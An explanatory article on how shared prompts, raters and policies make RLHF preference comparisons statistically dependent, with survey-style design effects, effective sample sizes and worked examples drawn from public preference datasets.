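# Statistical dependence among preference comparisons and the validity of reward models

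## What is assumed when preference comparisons are treated as independent?

A reward model is a neural network that scores text, usually a chatbot's response to a prompt. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Each such choice is a preference comparison. Developers collect many thousands of them, fit the reward model to them, and then use its scores to train a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

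The standard ways of fitting a reward model and measuring its accuracy treat comparisons as independent, as if each had its own prompt, rater and pair of responses. Real comparisons often share prompts, raters and responses. "Independent" can refer to at least three different assumptions, and whether this sharing does any harm depends on which one is meant.

### From a rater's choice to a likelihood

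*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In the second step, one or more policies (language models at a given stage of training) write responses to a prompt, and a rater, either a person or another AI model, chooses between two responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and much-copied example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors judged responses to some 33,000 training prompts. Most responses came from policies trained on human demonstrations, and some from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

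The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links choices to scores. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the chance that the rater prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

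To fit the reward model, developers look for the parameters θ that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model assigns to the choice the rater made in comparison i. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log L(θ) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ.

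The usual training loss is the negative of this sum, divided by n. Multiplying the probabilities assumes independence, which is easy to overlook because training code contains only the sum. The formula also has no term for the rater's identity. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics of RLHF, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that this amounts to assuming that all raters share one preference mechanism.

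### Independent labels, independent samples, independent tests

Multiplying the probabilities of comparisons assumes label independence, meaning that, given the true scores, one choice carries no information about another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe a mechanism that would yield the Bradley–Terry formula. Each rater adds a personal bias to the score of each response and picks the higher total. The formula holds exactly if the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. They also note that when a rater compares response 1 with response 2 and then with response 3, the rater's bias about response 1 is part of both differences, so the differences are not independent. Each comparison on its own can still follow Bradley–Terry, but multiplying their probabilities is no longer correct.

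Independence is most plausible when a different person makes each comparison. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistical literature, treats outcomes as independent under that design and expects dependence when one judge makes several comparisons. Even a design with one comparison per judge requires the judges to share the same underlying scores.

Sampling independence holds when the prompts, responses and raters are separate draws from the target population, meaning the prompts, raters and policies that the conclusions are meant to cover. Theoretical work often assumes this. For example, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) draws a new prompt from a fixed distribution for every ranking it analyses.

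Two comparisons on one prompt can satisfy label independence and still violate sampling independence. Suppose two strangers each judge a different pair of answers to the same question about tax law. Given the answers' true scores, their choices are independent. But both comparisons come from a single draw from the population of prompts, and a reward model that scores tax answers badly will probably get both wrong.

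Split independence requires the test comparisons to be independent of the training comparisons. A reward model may do better on prompts it was trained on, or on raters whose habits it has already fitted, than on new ones. Overlap in prompts is fairly easy to remove. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) standardised the text of every prompt and dropped each final-test comparison whose prompt also occurred in the data for training or earlier testing, which left 22,561 of 24,806 comparisons. These cover 12,554 prompts, or about 1.8 comparisons per prompt, so the final test has split independence with respect to exact prompts but still lacks sampling independence. Conversely, a dataset may have one comparison per prompt but draw them all from the same ten raters, and a random split will then put every rater in both the training and test sets.

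### Why pairs from one ranking are dependent

Ranking several responses at once is quicker than judging every pair separately. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine responses, then split each ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. These comparisons violate label independence whatever the rater's psychology, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

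If three responses A, B and C have equal true scores, three independent comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes. Two of these are circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, or the reverse), so the choices contradict one another a quarter of the time. Comparisons taken from a ranking are never circular. Once the rater has placed A above B and B above C, A must be above C, whereas under independence either result would be equally likely. Even two comparisons from a ranking are dependent when they share a response. A beats both B and C in a third of all rankings, compared with a quarter of the time under independence, so the labels "A beats B" and "A beats C" have a correlation of one third.

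The dependence comes from pairs that share a response. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, pairs with no response in common are independent, and *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses this to build its statistical tests. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but at most four of them can be chosen so that no two share a response. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes that the pairs deduced from choosing a single favourite among three or more items are not independent either.

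The effect of wrongly assuming independence depends on whether the ranking is complete. Zhu and colleagues compared the correct likelihood for a full ranking with the InstructGPT method, which they describe as replacing the true probability with a "product of marginals". With a linear reward and Plackett–Luce rankings, both methods converge on the right parameters because each pair taken alone still follows Bradley–Terry, but the pairwise method has larger variance in large samples. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) also reports similar performance for the two approaches on complete rankings. For partial rankings, *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) reports that extracting every available pair and weighting them all equally leaves an error in the estimated scores that does not vanish even with infinite data.

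InstructGPT also shows how easily people merge these assumptions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons were "very correlated within each labeling task". Lambert, describing the same data, attributes the correlation to the shared prompt. But each labelling task combined a prompt, a rater and a ranking, so label independence and sampling independence failed together. Having a different rater judge each pair would have removed the dependence created by the ranking, though the comparisons would still have shared a prompt.

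### Dependence acts through what the model leaves unexplained

Comparisons that share a prompt do not automatically cause a statistical problem. The problem arises when they share errors. In training, the relevant error is the residual: the label (1 if the first response won, 0 if it lost) minus the probability that the reward model predicted. It has two parts:

label − predicted probability = (label − true probability) + (true probability − predicted probability).

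The residual for each comparison combines the rater's noise with the model's own error. If labels are independent, the noise is uncorrelated across comparisons. But comparisons on the same prompt tend to share model error, since a fault in how the model scores answers to that prompt can affect every pair. Sampling dependence therefore affects training even when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Each comparison changes the parameters in proportion to its residual, so a cluster of similar residuals pushes them repeatedly in a similar direction.

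In evaluation, the right-or-wrong indicator takes the residual's place: 1 if the reward model agrees with the rater, 0 if it does not. Held-out accuracy is the average of these indicators over n comparisons, and its variance is

(1/n²) × (sum of the n variances + 2 × sum of the covariances between all pairs of comparisons).

The textbook formula, accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n, leaves out the covariances. It works well if the model's errors are spread evenly over prompts, raters and policies, because the covariances are then close to zero, however often a prompt recurs. If prompts rarely recur, leaving out the covariances between judgments on the same prompt also makes little difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. It grouped judgments by chatbot pair and prompt, and for pairs with at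 least 200 decisive judgments, more than 99.9% of the groups contained a single judgment. Keeping only one judgment per group changed the estimated preference margins by at most 0.00073.

### Clusters in a table of eight comparisons

A cluster is a set of comparisons that share a prompt, conversation, rater or policy. The invented test set below has two prompts, two raters and three policies, A, B and C. Each policy generated one response to each prompt.

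| Comparison | Prompt | Rater | Policies | Rater's choice | Reward model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A, B | A | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | A, C | A | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | A, B | A | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | B, C | B | yes |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | A, B | B | yes |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | B, C | C | no |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | A, C | C | no |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | B, C | C | no |

Held-out accuracy is five out of eight, or 62.5%. All three errors come from the reward model's low score for policy C's response to prompt 2. Both raters preferred that response whenever they saw it, but the model scored it below the other two.

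The eight rows form different clusters depending on which column groups them. Comparisons 1 to 4 share prompt 1, while comparisons 1, 2, 5 and 6 share rater 1. Policy clusters overlap because every comparison here involves two policies, so comparison 1 belongs to both A's cluster and B's.

Prompts and raters are crossed in this table, since each rater judged both prompts. If rater 1 had judged only prompt 1 and rater 2 only prompt 2, prompts would be nested in raters, and nobody could tell a difficult prompt from an unusual rater. *Whose Gold?* (2026) contrasts a nested dataset, PRISM, with a crossed one, MultiPref. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. Only a dataset of the second kind lets researchers measure directly how much raters disagree about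 the same pair.

The intra-cluster correlation expresses how strongly results within a cluster resemble each other. It is the share of total variance that lies between clusters:

intra-cluster correlation = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance).

The intra-cluster correlation also equals the correlation between two observations from the same cluster, because they share only the between-cluster part of the variance. In the table, the right-or-wrong results have a variance of 0 within prompt 1 and 0.25 within prompt 2, which averages 0.125. The accuracies for the two prompts, 1 and 0.25, have a variance of about 0.281. Chance variation within prompts accounts for 0.125 / 4, or about 0.031, of that, leaving 0.25 between prompts. The intra-cluster correlation by prompt is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125), or 0.67. The same calculation by rater gives −0.17,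 which is indistinguishable from zero with so little data. An estimate can fall below zero by chance, although a share of variance cannot. Two prompts are far too few for a usable estimate, but the example shows that one set of results can be heavily clustered by prompt and not noticeably by rater.

In practice, the correlation can be much lower and still matter. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and measured an intra-cluster correlation of 0.171 among responses to the same prompt. The responses therefore carried only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones.

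### What makes a held-out accuracy valid

A held-out accuracy is valid for a target population when it supports claims about new prompts, raters and policies from that population. The 62.5% in the table correctly describes those eight comparisons, but they provide a sample of only two prompts and two raters from which to generalize to new ones. A thousand more comparisons by the same raters on the same prompts would not increase the number of prompts or raters sampled.

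Independence does not guarantee validity, because independent labels can all be wrong in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes this bias from correlation among raters. If stressful working conditions persistently shifted what raters prefer, averaging would not remove the shift, even if the labels were independent. Correlation among raters would also reduce the effective number of observations. The distinction holds for any systematic bias, although the paper offers only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and does not measure such a shift.

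A reward model is used to train a policy that did not exist when the raters made their choices. Liu and colleagues argue that held-out accuracy does not guarantee good results from that training. Optimisation changes which responses the policy produces and favours those that the reward model scores too highly, including kinds of response that were rare or absent in the original comparisons.

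## Where do shared prompts, raters and policies come from in real preference datasets?

Preference datasets contain clusters mainly because clustered data is cheaper to collect. A rater who has already read a prompt can judge more responses to it quickly, good raters take time to find and train, and developers can only show raters responses from the policies they have at the time. A dataset with hundreds of thousands of comparisons may therefore contain judgments from only a few dozen people or responses from only a handful of models.

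### Prompts

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for 33,207 prompts. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, so there were between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before they dropped tied pairs. They describe the final total only as an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts.

The prompts formed clusters. Contractors wrote 6,623 of them, and OpenAI's customers submitted the other 26,584, an average of 5.35 per customer. One customer's prompts are likely to resemble each other, since many customers use a language model for one kind of task. OpenAI capped each customer at about 200 prompts and removed prompts that shared a long opening passage, which reduces the resemblance but can't eliminate it. The 14,399 customer prompts in the validation data were much more concentrated, averaging 27.96 per customer, so they came from only about 515 customers.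 None of those customers had prompts in the training set.

AI raters make it cheap to judge every response to a prompt. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 63,967 instructions, which yielded 340,025 pairs. Four responses can form six pairs, so the maximum was about 384,000, and ties probably account for most of the difference. GPT-4 scored all four responses in a single request, which the developers chose because scores from separate requests were less consistent. But anything peculiar to that request, such as an effect of response order, can affect all six pairs.

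Prompts also recur across datasets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, list the sources of several public datasets, and some sources appear repeatedly, including ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered. Some newer datasets are selections from older ones. Wang and colleagues took their general and science prompts from a different collection, WildChat, to avoid overlap with their previous dataset. Anyone who trains on one public dataset and tests on another needs to check for shared prompts.

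### Conversations

Comparisons from the same chat share text because each new prompt includes the earlier turns. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset. A crowdworker wrote a message, read two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. Workers chose the better response in the helpfulness task, while in the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

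A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so the roughly 162,000 comparisons came from about 40,000 conversations. By the fourth comparison, the prompt included three responses that the same worker had already picked, so an unusual first choice changes the prompt in every later comparison. The worker also wrote all the questions, so the comparisons in a conversation share a topic, a writing style and a rater.

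PRISM also ties the policy to the rater. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants opened a conversation on a subject of their choice and rated responses from up to four language models on a sliding scale. The software then kept the highest-rated model for the rest of the conversation and showed two of its responses at each turn. Of the 27,172 rated turns, 19,161 (71%) came after a conversation's opening turn. Most rated turns therefore compare responses from a single model, chosen by the participant's opening ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that these later pairs were more alike in style and content and received closer scores.

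PRISM records ratings, so the analyst decides how many comparisons to derive from them. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants, or about one pair per turn. Using every possible pair from the opening turns would raise the total to as many as 67,000 without adding any participants or conversations.

### Raters

If each of InstructGPT's training prompts went to only one of its roughly 40 contractors, the average contractor ranked responses to over 800 prompts. The contractors were also more alike than 40 randomly chosen people would be, because OpenAI selected them partly for their agreement with its researchers, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

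Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that raters on OpenAI's earlier project on summarising Reddit posts discussed difficult comparisons with one another in a chat room, and that the company dismissed the lowest performers. Such discussion can make raters' labels dependent even when those raters never judge the same pair. Most comparisons went to only one rater, but 10–20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool that the researchers used to check agreement.

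Fewer workers produced most of Anthropic's data. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept some of them for the rest of the project. The 80% figure describes that stage of collection, and other workers joined later through a second hiring platform.

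Recent datasets have many more raters, but some still come in groups. Over 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3, and three to five of them judged each comparison independently. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and another company, Translated, supplied those for multilingual prompts. Scale AI's raters mostly called one response clearly better, while Translated's ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. No kind of prompt went to both companies, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

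HelpSteer3 also understates how much raters disagree. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best for each comparison and discarded the comparison if even those differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, for the data that remained.

Arena, where anyone can vote, is at the other extreme. LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations* contains 33,000 votes from 13,000 IP addresses, about 2.5 votes per address. LMArena, which runs the site, describes the release as coming from over 13,000 users, but addresses correspond only roughly to people, since colleagues may share one and a single visitor may use several. Visitors write their own prompts, and according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which catalogues a larger release, prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. Votes can still cluster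 by time, since the larger release covers 17 April to 25 July 2025 and LMArena (2025) changed the site's interface on 27 May.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset has both crossed and nested parts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. But participants also wrote their own prompts, and *PLURAL* (2026) uses only those when it compares Community Alignment with a new dataset about values. This selection gives researchers prompts closer to what participants care about, but leaves out the prompts Meta prepared in advance, which are the natural ones to give to many people.

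### Policies

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF in three stages, each with different policies:

- **Base data.** A 52-billion-parameter model wrote the responses. Anthropic had fine-tuned it by context distillation, which makes a model behave roughly as if its prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue. This stage gave 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.
- **Rejection sampling.** The same kind of model wrote several candidate responses, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the base data selected among them. This gave 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons.
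- **Online data.** Workers talked to a succession of RLHF models, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. This gave 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness.

The rejection-sampling data depends on the base data, because the reward model used to select the responses shown to workers was trained on workers' choices in the base data. A habit shared by the early workers could therefore influence which responses later workers had to choose from.

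The workers also changed while the policies did. Bai and colleagues expect that the quality of the workers' output improved, and suspect that experienced workers drifted towards more esoteric conversations because the company discouraged repetition. If a reward model is less accurate on the online data than on the base data, the cause could be the policies, the workers or the topics. Bai and colleagues note that this makes it harder to judge whether online training worked. The mix of tasks also shifted, with 42,000 of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons belonging to the base data. However, Anthropic often ran several RLHF models at once in the final stage, which allows a fairer comparison among those models because workers used them during the same weeks.

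OpenAI's summarisation project had a simple check for this confounding. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one fixed policy. The share of comparisons favouring the human summaries stayed roughly constant, which suggests that raters' standards did not shift. The check would miss any drift that affected only other kinds of summary, but a similar check would have made HH-RLHF easier to interpret.

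Stiennon and colleagues write that they otherwise had no systematic plan for choosing policies and "chose what seemed best at the time". The resulting mix was uneven. Of the 47,145 comparisons used to train their third reward model, 23,689 had a human-written summary on one side, so about half the data shared a single source of text.

Responses from many different policies can still be similar. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values, although many of the people they surveyed preferred such responses. When they asked a model to write four responses reflecting diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Methods for training on preferences also learned people's differing values better from one model prompted this way than from ordinary samples of all 21 models.

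Community Alignment uses this prompting method, so the four responses in each set depend on each other by design. A model that has just written a religious answer is less likely to write another for the same set. This gives raters more varied responses to choose from, but the responses are not independent samples of how the model usually answers.

### Cluster counts and published identifiers

The table gives the main counts for seven datasets. The InstructGPT figures cover its training set, and the number of HH-RLHF conversations is an estimate based on an average of four comparisons per conversation.

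| Dataset | Comparisons | Prompts or conversations | Raters | Policies | Rater identifiers published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 200,000 to 1.2 million, before dropping ties | 33,207 prompts | About 40 | Mostly supervised, some RLHF | No, comparisons unpublished |
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 | About 40,000 conversations | About 20 gave 80% at one stage | Three classes | No |
| *UltraFeedback* | 340,025 | 63,967 prompts | 1 (GPT-4) | Four responses per prompt | Not needed, one known rater |
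| Arena, 2023 release | 33,000 | Up to 33,000 conversations | About 13,000 addresses | 20 | Yes, anonymised |
| PRISM | 27,172 rated turns | 8,011 conversations | 1,396 | 21 | Yes, pseudonymous |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | Up to 40,476 prompts | Over 6,400 | 17 | No |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 2,582 response sets with 10 or more raters | Over 3,000 | One prompted model per set | Yes, individual-level data |

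The number of raters for Community Alignment comes from the project's own page, *Community Alignment*, which describes an earlier release of about 200,000 comparisons.

Missing rater identifiers are a bigger problem than missing prompt identifiers. An analyst can usually rebuild prompt clusters by matching text, and can recognise turns of one HH-RLHF conversation by their shared opening, but can't tell from a label who gave it. The public HH-RLHF files contain only a chosen and a rejected transcript for each comparison, so nobody outside Anthropic can find out which comparisons came from its most prolific workers.

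The example records on *HelpSteer3*, NVIDIA's description page for the dataset, show up to three individual scores per comparison, each with a written reason, but no rater identifiers or names of the models that wrote the responses. An analyst can see that one rater disagreed with the other two, but not whether the same person disagrees across comparisons. An analyst can check this in PRISM, because the rows of *prism-alignment*, a public copy of the data, include a conversation number, a user number and the name of each model.

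Some PRISM participants use the whole rating scale and others only part of it, so Raj used participant identifiers to estimate a separate offset and slope for each person. Estimates for people who had given few ratings were pulled towards the average. This reduced the error in predicting participants' scores by 8.58% compared with one offset and slope for everybody. It can't be expected to improve held-out accuracy, because rescaling a person's scores with a positive slope doesn't change their order. Raj also tested whether demographic details could replace the identifiers. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically significant link to the estimates, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

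Outsiders can't trace shared prompts, raters or policies in the data behind most commercial reward models. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that the developers of most leading language models don't disclose their preference pairs.

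## How much information do comparisons with shared prompts and raters carry?

Ten people who each judge a hundred pairs produce as many labels as a thousand people who each judge one, but usually less information. Survey statisticians had the same problem when they interviewed several people in the same household or on the same street. Their solution applies directly to held-out accuracy, because accuracy is an average, like a survey result.

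### The design effect

A dataset has n comparisons, grouped into clusters of m comparisons each. Each comparison's right-or-wrong indicator has variance σ². Two indicators from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, so their covariance is ρσ². Indicators from different clusters are uncorrelated.

The variance of the accuracy is 1/n² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances. Each comparison also has m − 1 partners in its cluster, which gives n(m − 1) covariances when every pair counts twice, as the formula requires. Therefore

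variance of accuracy = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the comparisons were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/n. Clustering multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which the statistician Leslie Kish named the design effect in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. The design effect is 1 when ρ is zero. When ρ is 1, every comparison in a cluster has the same result, so the design effect is m and each cluster counts as one observation. Confidence intervals widen with the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22.5% wider.

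Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent comparisons that would give the same precision. With k clusters and an intra-cluster correlation of ρ, adding comparisons to each cluster brings the effective sample size closer to k/ρ but never past it. A single prompt with ρ = 0.2 can't provide more precision than five independent comparisons, however many pairs of responses people judge for it.

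Within a cluster, matching each additional independent judgment takes more judgments than matching the one before. According to a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, matching the precision of n₀ independent judgments takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) judgments from one cluster. If ρ is 0.1, it takes 9 judgments to match 5 independent ones and 81 to match 9, and no number of judgments can match 10.

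Repeated verdicts from one AI model soon stop adding much information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined sets of ten verdicts by the same model on the same item from the VerifyBench benchmark. Across 21 combinations of model and instructions, the intra-cluster correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The models were classifying single items, but a similar problem is likely when a developer asks one AI rater to judge the same pair ten times, because most of the rater's error on that pair will recur.

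An effective sample size matches only the variance of an average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using it as a real count in a binomial formula is only a rough approximation. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from cluster to cluster. The choice between the two models matters most for rare failures. The binomial approximation is usually good enough for an accuracy near 70% estimated from hundreds of effective comparisons across many clusters.

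### Clusters of unequal size

Real clusters vary in size, and the large ones do most of the damage because they contain most of the correlated pairs. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, review the problem for medical trials that assign whole clinics or communities to a treatment. They give the form

design effect = 1 + [(CV² + 1) × m̄ − 1] × ρ,

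where m̄ is the average cluster size and CV is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average. They recommend allowing for unequal sizes when CV is above 0.23.

Preference data can far exceed that threshold. Suppose 100 raters make 8,000 comparisons, with 20 of them making 320 each and the other 80 making 20 each. The busiest 20 then supply 80% of the data, the same share that Bai and colleagues found at one stage of Anthropic's project. The mean number of comparisons per rater is 80, but it rises to 260 when each rater is weighted by the number of comparisons they made. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 6.2, whereas the equal-cluster formula with m = 80 would give 2.6. The effective sample size is about 1,300, less than half of the 3,100 obtained from the simpler formula.

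Giving less weight to comparisons by prolific raters recovers part of the loss. With the best weights, a second formula from Rutterford and colleagues gives an effective sample size of about 2,030. The weighted accuracy also measures something slightly different, shifting from accuracy on the average comparison towards accuracy for the average rater.

### Two comparisons that share a response

Comparisons on one prompt often have a response in common, and this creates a correlation that follows from the arithmetic of differences. Suppose responses A, B and C have independent qualities, each with variance v, and a rater always picks the better response. The rater's two choices depend on the differences

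A's quality − B's quality, and A's quality − C's quality.

Each difference has variance 2v. Their covariance is v, because only A's quality occurs in both. Their correlation is therefore v/2v, or 1/2.

A choice shows only the sign of a difference, which lowers the correlation to 1/3, the same as for two pairs taken from one ranking. The covariance between the two outcomes is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and each outcome has variance 1/4.

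Judgment noise weakens the link. If each judgment adds its own independent error with variance w to the difference in quality, the correlation between the judged differences falls to v/(2v + w). Cattelan gives the same covariance structure for contests between animals, with w set to 1. If the qualities and errors also follow normal distributions, a correlation of r between the judged differences becomes a correlation of (2/π) × arcsin(r) between the choices:

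| Judgment noise (w) | Correlation of judged differences | Correlation of choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Equal to the variance of one response's quality (v) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Equal to the variance of the true difference (2v) | 0.25 | 0.16 |

This correlation is compatible with label independence, because it arises only across repeated draws of responses, when an unusually good A wins both comparisons.

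The figure of 1/3 also cannot replace ρ in the design effect for accuracy. Its sign depends on which response the analyst lists first, whereas the correlation between right-or-wrong indicators depends on the reward model's errors and has to be estimated from data. If a reward model scores A too highly, it will tend to be right when A wins and wrong when A loses. It will therefore tend to be wrong on both of two comparisons that A loses, but right on one and wrong on the other if A wins only one.

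This kind of sharing reduced precision in one benchmark. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four language models each write a research proposal for each of 200 groups of papers. An AI judge compared all six pairs of proposals in each group, so every proposal took part in three comparisons. They estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random redraws of the data. Redrawing whole groups instead of single pairs made the confidence intervals for the models' Bradley–Terry scores 11–27% wider, a design effect of 1.2 to 1.6. The ranking of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 redraws. The lost precision didn't matter here because the models were far enough apart, which won't be true of every comparison between models.

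### The most that a ranking can reveal

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but it can supply only about half as much information as 36 independent choices between evenly matched responses. Each independent choice would supply one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, for a total of 36 bits. The ranking picks out one of 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so it supplies at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits.

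The maximum information per pair falls as rankings get longer. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and at most 4.6 bits, or 0.76 bits per pair, while a ranking of nine gives at most 0.51 bits per pair. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings therefore contained at most about 152,000 bits if every ranking had four responses, and 613,000 if every ranking had nine.

A ranking carries the maximum number of bits only if every order is equally likely beforehand. If three of the nine responses are obviously poor, placing them at the bottom supplies little information. Some of the remaining bits reflect noise in the rater's judgments rather than the quality of the responses. Bits also can't be treated as effective comparisons, because the effective sample size depends on what the analyst is estimating.

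Rankings are still a reasonable way to collect data because they require less reading. A rater reads nine responses to produce the ranking. Getting 18.5 bits from independent pairs would take at least 19 pairs, so the rater would have to read at least 38 different responses.

### A test set of 8,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 8,000 comparisons, eight for each of 1,000 prompts, and measures an accuracy of 70%. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 8,000), or 0.51 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±1.0 points.

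If the right-or-wrong indicators have an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2 within prompts, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. The 8,000 comparisons then carry as much information as about 3,300 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±1.6 points.

The comparisons also came from 20 raters, who made 400 each. If the correlation within raters is 0.02, the design effect becomes

1 + 7 × 0.2 + 399 × 0.02 = 1 + 1.4 + 7.98 = 10.38.

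| Clustering taken into account | Design effect | Effective comparisons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8,000 | ±1.0 points |
| Prompts | 2.4 | About 3,300 | ±1.6 points |
| Raters | 9.0 | About 890 | ±3.0 points |
| Prompts and raters | 10.4 | About 770 | ±3.2 points |

The correlation within raters is a tenth of the correlation within prompts, but it adds more than five times as much variance because each comparison shares its rater with 399 others and its prompt with only 7. A small correlation can therefore add more variance than a large one when its clusters are much larger. If 400 raters had made 20 comparisons each, the same within-rater correlation of 0.02 would have added only 0.38 to the design effect.

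Having only 20 raters also caps the effective number of comparisons at 20/0.02, or 1,000. Even if those raters judged a million new prompts, the interval could not be narrower than about ±2.8 points.

The calculation adds the prompt and rater terms, which assumes that prompts and raters contribute variance separately. It also assumes that no two comparisons share both a prompt and a rater, so a different person judged each of the eight comparisons on a prompt. If one person judged several pairs for the same prompt, the calculation would need a third term for anything peculiar to that person's view of that prompt.

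A third term could be large. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for 290 sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the random variance, particular combinations of annotator and sentence for 22.9%, and sentence difficulty for 7.3%.

Raters may also form clusters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who make one judgment each but work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 within groups, the design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 judgments carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. A dataset with one comparison per rater can therefore still contain a few very large clusters, such as the staff of one labelling company.

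### How large are the correlations in practice?

The values of 0.2 and 0.02 in the example are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that nobody has directly measured the intra-cluster correlation among RLHF raters. Correlations from other fields give only a loose guide. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most fall between 0 and 0.20 in practice, but the overall range is very wide. For reward models, the nearest evidence comes from studies of human preferences and tests of language models.

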